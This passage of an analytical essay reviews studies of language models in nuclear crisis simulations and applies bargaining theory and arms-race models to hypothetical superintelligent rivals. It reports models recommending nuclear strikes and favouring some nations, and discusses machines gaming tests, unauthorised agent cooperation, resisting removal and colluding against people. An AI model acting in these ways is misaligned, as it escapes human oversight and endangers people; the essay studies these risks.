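League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and because their game differed from Payne's in both its aims and its moves, they cannot say which difference mattered. If they are right, a government can still choose what objective to give an AI adviser, but a machine that was itself a party to a conflict would have its own objectives. Its behavior in a game with assigned objectives would then be a poor guide to how it would act in that conflict.

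### A benchmark that finds restraint

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 crises written by international relations experts and asked them to recommend one of five responses to each, from no escalation to a nuclear strike. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

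Payne's results differ partly because he counts games, which lasted 16 turns on average, whereas the benchmark counts single answers. If two players each had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, nearly half of all 16-turn games would include nuclear use. Payne lists 28 moves at the level of nuclear use that were not the last of their game. Even if both sides' last moves in all 21 games had also been at that level, the total would be 70 of about 650 moves, or 11 percent. That is still several times the benchmark's rate, but far below the 95 percent Payne found when counting games.

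The benchmark also addresses some objections to smaller studies. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, including some on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They shuffled the order of the options, which made little difference in the escalation questions. They also reran some questions with "none of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, but across all topics, most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an option already on the list. A fixed list of options may therefore affect answers less than critics suspect, at least for single decisions. The benchmark does not test what happens when one decision leads to another, as in Payne's games.

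When a model received the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. The two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, were also the least consistent. A government that consulted an AI adviser might therefore get a different recommendation if it asked the same question again.

### How much wording matters

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike at the end of a contest over an imaginary resource. Only the model's own side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent varied how much a strike would help, ran each version 30 times, and translated the instructions into three other languages. The table shows how often some of the models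 launched.

| | Losing unless it launches | Neither side ahead | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, English** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, English** | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, English** | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese** | 90% | 17% | 0% |

Touchent then told Sonnet, in English, to reason in Japanese. In the version where Sonnet was winning anyway, it launched in 37 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent when told to reason in English. Without any instruction about which language to reason in, the rate had been only 40 percent. Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs, which the instructions never raised. When its English reasoning used moral language, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, and otherwise in 11 of 17. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

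GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies. It launched in all of Touchent's English runs and reached the level of nuclear use in all of Payne's deadline games, but it recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its benchmark answers. Experimental design evidently matters a great deal, so one result cannot establish that a model is warlike or peaceful.

A model's choices also depend on which country it leads or advises. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since real states have different nuclear policies. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test whose results are harder to defend. The leader of a country at war could save 1,000 civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike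 would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The same model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck the United States when it led China. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, did not behave this way.

Pressure in the instructions can also push models towards confrontation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more after instructions that emphasised coercion. Escalation in that study included harsh statements and economic pressure as well as military moves, so it fell far short of nuclear war. In the benchmark, the extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival had smaller effects, raising the rate of nuclear threats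 and use by at most 8 percentage points.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because they learn from published texts, and nuclear strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and keep their doubts to private meetings. Touchent's results fit this account fairly well, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims. But neither study trained a model on different texts to see whether its behaviour changed.

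### Whether the models take it seriously

A model that recognises a crisis as fiction may play it like a board game, where losing harms no one. Touchent deliberately presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This suggests that the game framing removes some of their restraint. In the benchmark, which presents its crises as policy questions, refusals and nuclear use were both rare.

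The objection that models may treat these simulations as fiction is only partly reassuring. An army that wanted a model's advice would be unlikely to accept one that refused to discuss the subject, and its officers might well describe a real crisis in the same language as their exercises. None of these experiments made a model believe that the weapons were real, so they don't show whether a model that believed this would be more careful.

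### The comparison with people

Most of these studies include no human players, so it is hard to say whether the models are more warlike than people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), like the work of Lamparth and colleagues, does compare models with people, in this case students who played the same geopolitical simulations in courses at American universities. Each group of students played a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action at a time. Students are not national leaders, so even a close match between them and the models would be weak evidence about how a president would behave.

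Human players in wargames also escalate, as they did in RAND's game about East Asia. League and Dawson point out that games push players to act in a way that real crises do not. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame whose players included the actual secretary of defense, a war in Europe ended in a full nuclear exchange. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War wargames and found that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

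It would be unfair to compare models in a game with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne also notes that eighty years is a short record, and that we can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues recommend putting their questions to many human experts, because even experts disagree sharply about such decisions.

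## Whether superhuman machines would fight each other

Experiments with today's models give little idea of how superintelligences would treat each other. A theory of war that assumes rational leaders is a better starting point, and it may fit such machines better than it fits people.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal should leave both better off than fighting would. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a stock of computing power. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses of 0.1 whether or not it won. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The larger the losses from war, the wider this range becomes.

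Fearon set aside two common explanations of war: that leaders are irrational, and that they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Irrationality should matter less for a superintelligence. The second explanation might also matter less, because a machine that is a party to the war would lose its own resources. That leaves three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a deal: they hide information, they cannot trust each other's promises, or they cannot divide the stakes.

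No one can use these reasons to predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, whether a particular crisis ends in war is largely a matter of chance.

### Bluffing and inspection

In the example, both sides know the odds. If A instead puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7, A insists on at least 0.5 of the prize and B on at least 0.6, so no deal can satisfy both. Fully rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. It could share what it knows, but each side has a reason to bluff.

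Suppose A does not know how much war would hurt B. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost only 0.1. A can make one final demand. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.9 only if its costs are high. If A expects 0.5 from war, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A, which is more than 0.7, so A makes it and runs a 40 percent risk of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would make the same announcement if they were high. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk.

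Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was much weaker. Japan knew from good intelligence and years of army reform that its chances were better than Russia believed. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and Japan could not explain how it expected to win without revealing its plan.

The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers what could still lead very capable systems to fight. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Chalmers called AI.) One essay in the series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes how such systems could prove what states can only assert. If B can prove that its costs of fighting are low whenever that is true, A will treat silence as a sign that they are high. B then gains nothing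 from secrecy, and A can choose a demand that B will accept.

Proof is riskier when it exposes a weakness, as it would have for Japan. Clifton suggests that each machine could copy itself and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed to reach a bargain, which is a way of negotiating that no general staff could use.

Inspection might still fail. A complex system's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that a rival could assess it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Two machines built differently might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence about weapons that nobody has used.

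Better information does not always favour peace. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. If a machine inspected its rival and found that the rival would break any agreement, it would have less reason to put off fighting.

### When power is about to shift

Commitment problems can lead to war even if both sides are fully informed. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

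In the running example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B. These values add up to more than 1, so no division of the prize can stop both from wanting to attack. If striking first changed A's probability of winning by only 0.05 either way, a surprise attack would be worth 0.55 to A and 0.35 to B, and a deal could satisfy both.

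Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 believed that striking first gave a large advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Machines with new weapons would have no such record of peace. But a machine with copies of itself in many places might be harder to destroy by surprise than a government in one capital.

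A preventive war can happen even if neither side gains an advantage by striking first. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize that yields 1 in every period, and all later periods together count nine times as much as the present one. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from the next period on its chance will be only 0.2. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in the present period and in every later one. These numbers are an illustration based on Powell's model.

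| | This period | All later periods | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fights now** | 0.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 5.0 |
| **A waits and gets the best B can credibly offer** | 1 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 3.7 |

B can offer A at most the whole prize today. Once B is stronger, fighting would give it 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period, so it will never let A keep more than 0.3 per period. A therefore attacks. Both sides would do better if A received 0.6 in every period, which would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, compared with 5 and 3 if they fight. But A knows that B would have no reason to keep a promise to pay 0.6 once it is stronger.

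Powell's general rule is that war follows when one side's power grows by more in one period than war would destroy. In the example, B could expect 3 from a war now and 7 from a war in the next period. That 7 is worth 6.3 today because each period counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. B's power therefore grows by 3.3, which is more than the 2 that war would destroy.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance fell by 0.1 per period, it would take four periods to reach 0.2. B could let A have the whole prize for those four periods and 0.3 of it afterwards. This would be worth about 5.4 to A, so A would not attack. Machines that design better successors could shift power much faster than a new army law or a railway does, and leave less time for such concessions.

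Fearon adds that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more, even if it does not fear a later attack. In 1914 Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise after Russia's army had grown.

A rising power can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away part of its new strength. European states once expected a neighbour that gained territory to let them make matching gains. A machine that was pulling ahead could likewise give its rival some computing power.

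Such concessions can cause a new problem when they go to the stronger side. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which rivals can keep making such concessions peacefully if each one shifts power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts power a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might. Computing power is easy to hand over in small amounts, but a weapon design is harder because a rival either has it or does not.

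### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some disputed things cannot be divided. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who would become king of Spain, and having two kings take turns would have been absurd. Two machines might similarly disagree about which of them should control a weapon that could disarm everyone else.

Powell shows that even then, both sides would prefer some deal to war. A and B could draw lots, giving A the whole prize with probability 0.6. The draw has the same odds as war but avoids the damage, so it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 if they fight. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

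Machines could easily run a fair lottery for a prize that cannot be divided, but the loser may refuse to give it up. An indivisible stake is therefore another commitment problem, and getting the loser to accept the result depends on whether the machines can make binding promises.

### Programs that read each other

A could trust B's promise more if it could read the code that governed B's future behaviour. Computer scientists have studied this idea using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side arms although both would do better if neither did. In their version, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

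The simplest peaceful program holds back if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise arms. When two copies face each other, both hold back, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then arm. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a trivial edit to one program, such as an added comment, would end the cooperation.

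*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a sturdier solution. In one version, a program holds back if and only if it can prove that the other will too, so nobody can exploit it. When two such programs meet, both hold back, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs will hold back. If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and hold back, which makes the statement true. The system can prove that this is so, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, it can prove the statement, so both programs hold back.

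Real programs cannot search forever, but the result still holds if they can search for long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues verified their version of the theory in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) using Lean, software that checks proofs.

Programs can also predict each other by simulation, though two programs that simulate each other could keep doing so forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by sometimes cooperating without simulating the other. If it does so 5 percent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, and every program in the chain then cooperates. With three players, each simulation would start almost two more on average, and the number would grow without limit.

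Peace is possible if machines can read each other's code, but two programs that always arm are still in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that inspection achieves nothing if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. Tests have this weakness, since a machine that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. Warring machines would also have to inspect hardware, because inspecting a peaceful program doesn't help if a different program controls the missiles.

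In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read strategic code. They showed the models 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time. These programs were far simpler than a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

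They also had one model write programs with three different aims and calculated which aims would spread through a population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative programs was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, programs that aimed only to raise their own score took over, so open code evidently does not always favour cooperation.

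### A shared successor

Two machines might avoid having to trust each other by replacing themselves with a single system. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which rivals build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the running example, it might use 60 percent of the prize for A's goals and 40 percent for B's. If the old machines then shut down, neither is left to break the deal or arm against the other. Jervis observed that human leaders cannot bind their successors, but these machines would design their successor to keep the treaty.

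Each machine would still have to check that the other had not hidden a loyalty to itself in the design. The handover would also be dangerous, since whichever machine gave up its weapons first would be at the other's mercy. They could hand over control gradually, but only if neither could win by attacking partway through.

Building a trustworthy successor might also take a long time, and a machine that worked on one could fall behind a rival that worked on weapons. Clifton thinks this pressure is most plausible early on, when several systems are developing side by side. Early machines might also be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect each other or redesign themselves, in which case they would be little better than people at making promises.

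### Commitments that collide

Machines that can make binding promises of peace can also make binding threats. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that they might rush to make such commitments before thinking them through.

Suppose two machines, A and B, are bargaining over a prize. A can commit itself to accept no less than 68% of it, and B can commit itself to let A have no more than 52%. If neither commits, they settle on 60% for A. If only one commits, the other does best by giving way, so they still reach a deal. If both commit, they fight, because no split can satisfy both.

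| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| **A commits** | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 |

The table gives A's payoff first. Committing raises a machine's payoff by 0.08 if its rival is flexible and lowers it by 0.02 if the rival has committed too, so a machine does better on average by committing if the chance that its rival has committed is below 80 percent. If neither machine can see whether the other has committed, one equilibrium is for each to commit 80 percent of the time, which leads to war 64 percent of the time.

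If machines can see each other's commitments, each has an incentive to commit first. A machine might even avoid studying its rival, because learning of the rival's commitment would give it a reason to give in. Being smarter does not obviously help, since the incentive is to act before thinking.

Kokotajlo considers agents that look only at the consequences of their choices and ignore how those choices came about. Such an agent gives in to a threat whenever resisting would have worse consequences. An agent that refused on principle to reward bullying would give its rivals less reason to commit first, but two such agents could still go to war if they disagreed about what counted as bullying.

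Clifton suggests backup rules, such as "if our commitments conflict, we will settle the matter by this other procedure". These help only if the machines' backup rules are compatible with each other. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed another solution. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes mainly that the method could stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

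Better tools for making commitments could increase the risk of war. Clifton warns that even a partial improvement in these tools might encourage machines to make more threats, and so to carry out more of them. It would be safer if machines learned to make conditional, peaceful promises before irreversible threats, but nothing guarantees that order.

### Goals that leave little room for a deal

The range of possible deals exists because both sides want to avoid the losses from war. People want to avoid war for many reasons, such as protecting their own lives and families. A machine that cared only about the prize would count damage to itself as a loss only if it left the machine with less of the prize. If each side's losses from war were 0.01 instead of 0.1, A's share would have to fall between 0.59 and 0.61, and a small disagreement about the odds of winning could rule out every deal.

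Some goals would make a machine more willing to gamble. A machine that saw no value in anything short of the whole prize would prefer a war it might win to any partial share. Even so, it would do better with Powell's lottery, which could give it the same odds without the losses of war.

Spite is worse, because a spiteful machine counts its rival's losses as gains, which partly make up for its own losses. An unforgiving machine would rather punish its rival forever than accept terms it dislikes. Clifton thinks pure forms of these goals are unlikely, but that training could produce milder versions. If developers reward systems for outscoring their opponents, a system can do well by harming an opponent more than it harms itself. Training a military AI in simulated battles might reward it in this way. If Hume's view of values is right, the system would not outgrow the habit just by becoming more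 intelligent.

### An armed peace

Avoiding war would not necessarily end the arms race. In the example, A's share depends on its 0.6 chance of victory. If A stopped arming while B continued, that chance would fall and B would ask for a larger share. Each side therefore has to keep arming to hold its share.

In Fearon's later model of arming, the build-up usually stops at a stable level. But if even the smallest lead is enough for victory, both sides keep building forever and neither attacks.

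An armed peace may also become too expensive. Suppose two equal rivals each hold half the prize. A war would cost each side 0.1 per period and leave the winner with no need for arms, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period to each. If the arms needed to hold its half cost each side 0.15 per period, peace is worth only 0.35, and both prefer to fight. President Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

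Coe and Dalton add that a large stock of weapons makes war cheaper to start, because states have already paid for much of what they need to fight. Machines might be especially tempted to fight such a war if they expected to destroy their rival completely and then put all its computing power to other uses. Disarming together would be better for both, but it would require the kind of promise they could not make in the first place.

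### Whether they would be rivals at all

Two machines that want exactly the same thing have no reason to fight over resources. If both only want to cure as many diseases as possible, neither cares which one controls the computers. They might disagree about methods, but they could usually settle that with evidence.

Whether copies of a single model would fight each other is hard to predict. They may share all their code and still be rivals if each pursues its own interests or those of its own user. In Payne's games, using the same model on both sides did not reliably keep a crisis from turning nuclear, although the researchers had assigned the opposing goals. Copies that served two hostile governments would still be weapons as long as the governments made the decisions.

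Copies have an unusual reason to cooperate. If two of them face the same choice and reason in the same way, they will both arm or both hold back, and both do better if they hold back. Whether this is a good reason to hold back is a much older question. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both yields $1,000 more. But people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

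Partners that are similar but not identical have been discussed only informally, and copies at war would soon become partners of this kind. One might be winning while the other was losing, and each would have its own memories and orders. The more their situations differed, the less one could infer about the other from its own reasoning.

In 2026, investigators found that large numbers of one developer's agents had cooperated without permission. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of these agents ended their own runs to get information for others. A war might therefore be more likely between models from different developers than between copies of the same model.

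Peace between machines would not necessarily make people safer. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on self-improving AGIs, suggests that several competing systems tend to be safer for humanity than a single dominant one. That advantage would shrink if the systems were very good at making deals, because they could divide the world among themselves and leave people out. The inspections and binding promises that would help machines avoid fighting each other would also help them act together against people.

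## When machines design the next machines

In every past arms race, people designed the next weapon. HMS *Dreadnought*, for example, did not help engineers design the ships that replaced it. AI systems could design better successors, which could then do the same, and this loop is the basis of Chalmers's intelligence explosion. An arms race with this loop might continue indefinitely, settle into a balance, or end with one side able to dominate all the others. Biologists have long studied arms races that have no designers, and their findings offer a first comparison.

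### Arms races in nature

If foxes get faster, only the faster rabbits live long enough to breed, and then only the faster foxes can catch them. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), explain how this mutual pressure can produce runaway escalation. Their best-known explanation for why one side has an advantage is the life-dinner principle, which says that losing a chase kills the rabbit but only deprives the fox of a meal. Slow rabbits therefore leave fewer descendants than slow foxes do, and rabbits tend to stay ahead.

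The naval race before 1914 fits this surprisingly well. Britain had more to lose at sea than Germany did, and it built more warships, though money also played a large part.

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported a pattern in the fossil record that suggests how such races go over millions of years. Within a group of similar organisms, old lineages were no less likely to go extinct than young ones. Van Valen proposed that organisms kept adapting but became no safer, because their predators, parasites and competitors kept improving too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is.

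Escalation in any one trait usually stops because it takes too many resources from other needs. A rabbit that put all its energy into leg muscle would have none left for breeding, so rabbits' speed levels off, much as arms levels do under Richardson's fatigue term. Sometimes a race ends because one side dies out. But a faster rabbit does not produce better mutations than a slow one, so nature provides little evidence about races in which winning one round helps a side design its next improvement.

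### Programs that evolve against each other

Computer experiments can run the same kind of race in days. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put numbers in order. The goal was to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known design used 60. Evolution alone got down to 65 and then stalled. Hillis then added a second population made up of test problems, which scored points when networks failed to sort them. Once most networks could solve a problem, it stopped scoring and harder ones replaced it. Against these problems, the networks evolved to use 61 comparisons.

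That race made both sides better and then reached a limit, because no network can sort 16 numbers in a few comparisons. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a race with more turns in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and within another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

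The researchers thought the race would end there. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to stand on a box and slide it to the shelter, exploiting a quirk in the simulated physics. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well, which left the seekers nothing to use and ended the race. By then there had been twice as many strategies as someone who understood the rules might have predicted after seeing the first few. A general might make the same mistake by expecting a race between military programs to stop at the last strategy anyone could think of.

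The most recent experiment comes closer to war between programs. It uses Core War, a game dating from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise the warriors. As a baseline, they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 written by people, with 1,000 revisions each time. Together these specialists beat or tied 96 percent of the human warriors, but a typical one, having learned to beat a single opponent, beat or tied only 28 percent by itself.

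Kumar and colleagues then had the model evolve a new warrior in each round to beat earlier winners, and they repeated this race from 96 different starting points. To measure progress, they tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors not used in the race. The winners beat or tied more of these opponents as the rounds went on, and one of the best beat 80 percent of them.

How often the race went in circles depended on how many past winners each new program had to beat. If it had to beat only the last one, the winners could cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and then rock returns. Kumar and colleagues counted loops in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. They found 77 percent fewer loops when each new program faced up to ten earlier winners instead of just the latest. Similarly, an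 army that prepares only for the newest threat can lose to an old one. Soldiers in Ukraine went back to nets and shotguns to stop some of the most modern drones at the front.

The 96 races also drifted towards similar behaviour, although the warriors' code stayed as varied as before. The drift was weak, visible only as an average over many runs, and on the fitted trend it would take an enormous number of rounds to complete. Within a single run, behaviour settled down partly because of the experiment's design, since each new opponent makes less difference when the list of opponents is already long.

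Strategies escalated in all three experiments, sometimes cycled, and then slowed or stopped. None of the experiments could have produced an explosion, because the designer never changed. GPT-4.1 mini was no better at writing warriors in the last round than in the first. In early trials, Kumar and colleagues also saw no significant gain from using larger models, so a more capable designer did not obviously make better weapons, at least in this small world. That bears on Chalmers's question of how closely other abilities follow general intelligence.

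### Who does the selecting

Competition might also change machines' goals. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it will make them selfish, meaning they will spread themselves at the expense of others. Natural selection needs only variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread, and AI systems have all three. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies that hand more control to AI will outcompete those that don't, and that the systems that spread most will be those good at gaining influence and resisting removal. Hutter's society of machines competing for computing power rests on similar reasoning.

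In *The selfish machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people do the selecting and can look ahead. They compare AI development to animal breeding. People did not breed the wolves that bit them, so dogs became tame even though breeders competed. Selection favours selfishness only if the selected trait is the ability to spread without anyone's approval. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would become dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

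This reply is strong for machines used as weapons. Ukrainian units reorder the attack drones that reach their targets and blow up. A design spreads because individual drones destroy themselves, so this selection does not favour self-preservation. An army does want its machines to be aggressive towards the enemy, but breeders have long produced guard dogs that attack strangers and obey their owners. The reply's weak point is inspection, because a breeder can see a dog bite, but a program that behaves well only during tests would pass them and be copied.

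A machine that designs its successor has the same problem that people have with the machines they design, because the successor may not share its goals. Admirals in 1909 did not have this problem with their next battleships, which had no goals of their own.

This worry could restrain a race in which the machines themselves are the parties. Suppose two machines are evenly matched, so each has a 50 percent chance of prevailing. If only one replaces itself with a smarter successor, its side's chance rises to 80 percent. If both do, they are evenly matched again. But a successor has only a 60 percent chance of keeping its maker's goals, and is worthless to its maker if it doesn't. Building alone therefore gives a machine a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent chance of prevailing with its goals preserved, slightly less than the 50 percent it has if neither builds. If its rival builds, its chance is 20 percent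 if it holds back and 30 percent if it builds too. This is a stag hunt, in which each machine prefers that neither builds but will build if it expects the other to.

The outcome depends heavily on that 60 percent. Below 40 percent, neither machine would build a successor, whatever the other did. Above 62.5 percent, both would build one regardless of the other's choice, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Better ways of keeping successors loyal would therefore remove the machines' main reason to hold back, even though they sound like a safety measure.

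### When a lead grows

If both machines build successors, the effect of a small head start depends on how a side's capability affects its rate of improvement. Let x be a side's level of AI capability, and suppose A starts at 1 and B at 0.9. The table compares three simple growth laws.

| Growth law | B's level when A reaches 10 | B's level when A reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **dx/dt = √x** (percentage growth slows as x rises) | 9.7 | 99 |
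| **dx/dt = x** (percentage growth stays constant) | 9 | 90 |
| **dx/dt = x²** (percentage growth speeds up as x rises) | 4.7 | 8.3 |

The middle row is ordinary exponential growth. A stays 11 percent ahead forever, because both sides grow by the same factor in any given period. In the top row, B nearly catches up.

The bottom row is different. Its solution is x = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. At t = 0.9, A is at 10 and B is at 4.7, so A's level is about 2.1 times B's. At t = 0.99, it is 12 times B's. At t = 1, the formula makes A infinite while B is only at 9. Physical limits would stop A well before that, and B might then catch up, but B could be very far behind in the meantime.

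Under this law, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, just as in Chalmers's example of chip designers who run on the chips they design. In his example, the whole series of doublings takes four years, so one unit of t is four years.

In all three rows, B reaches any given level about a tenth of a time unit after A does. The delay stays the same, a little over five months in Chalmers's example, because each side's progress depends only on its own level. But what A can achieve in that time grows from a small improvement early on to most of the explosion near the end.

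Suppose B's spies and engineers also copy from A, and copying alone would halve the gap every year. Under exponential growth, this always brings B closer to A in relative terms. Under dx/dt = x², it does so only while B's own research takes more than a year to double its capability. Once that doubling takes less than a year, A pulls away despite the copying.

Self-improvement can make a race between machines different in kind from earlier arms races, but only if machines improve at a faster percentage rate as they become more capable. If growth stays exponential, the race resembles earlier ones with shorter intervals between generations.

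### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there in 2026 with access to internal data on models, computing power and staff. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

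*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the speed-up and guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. On those figures, research went 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have gone about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. But readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

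A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain. The law dx/dt = x² requires the pace to keep rising with every improvement, and one year of data cannot show that it will. A new method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

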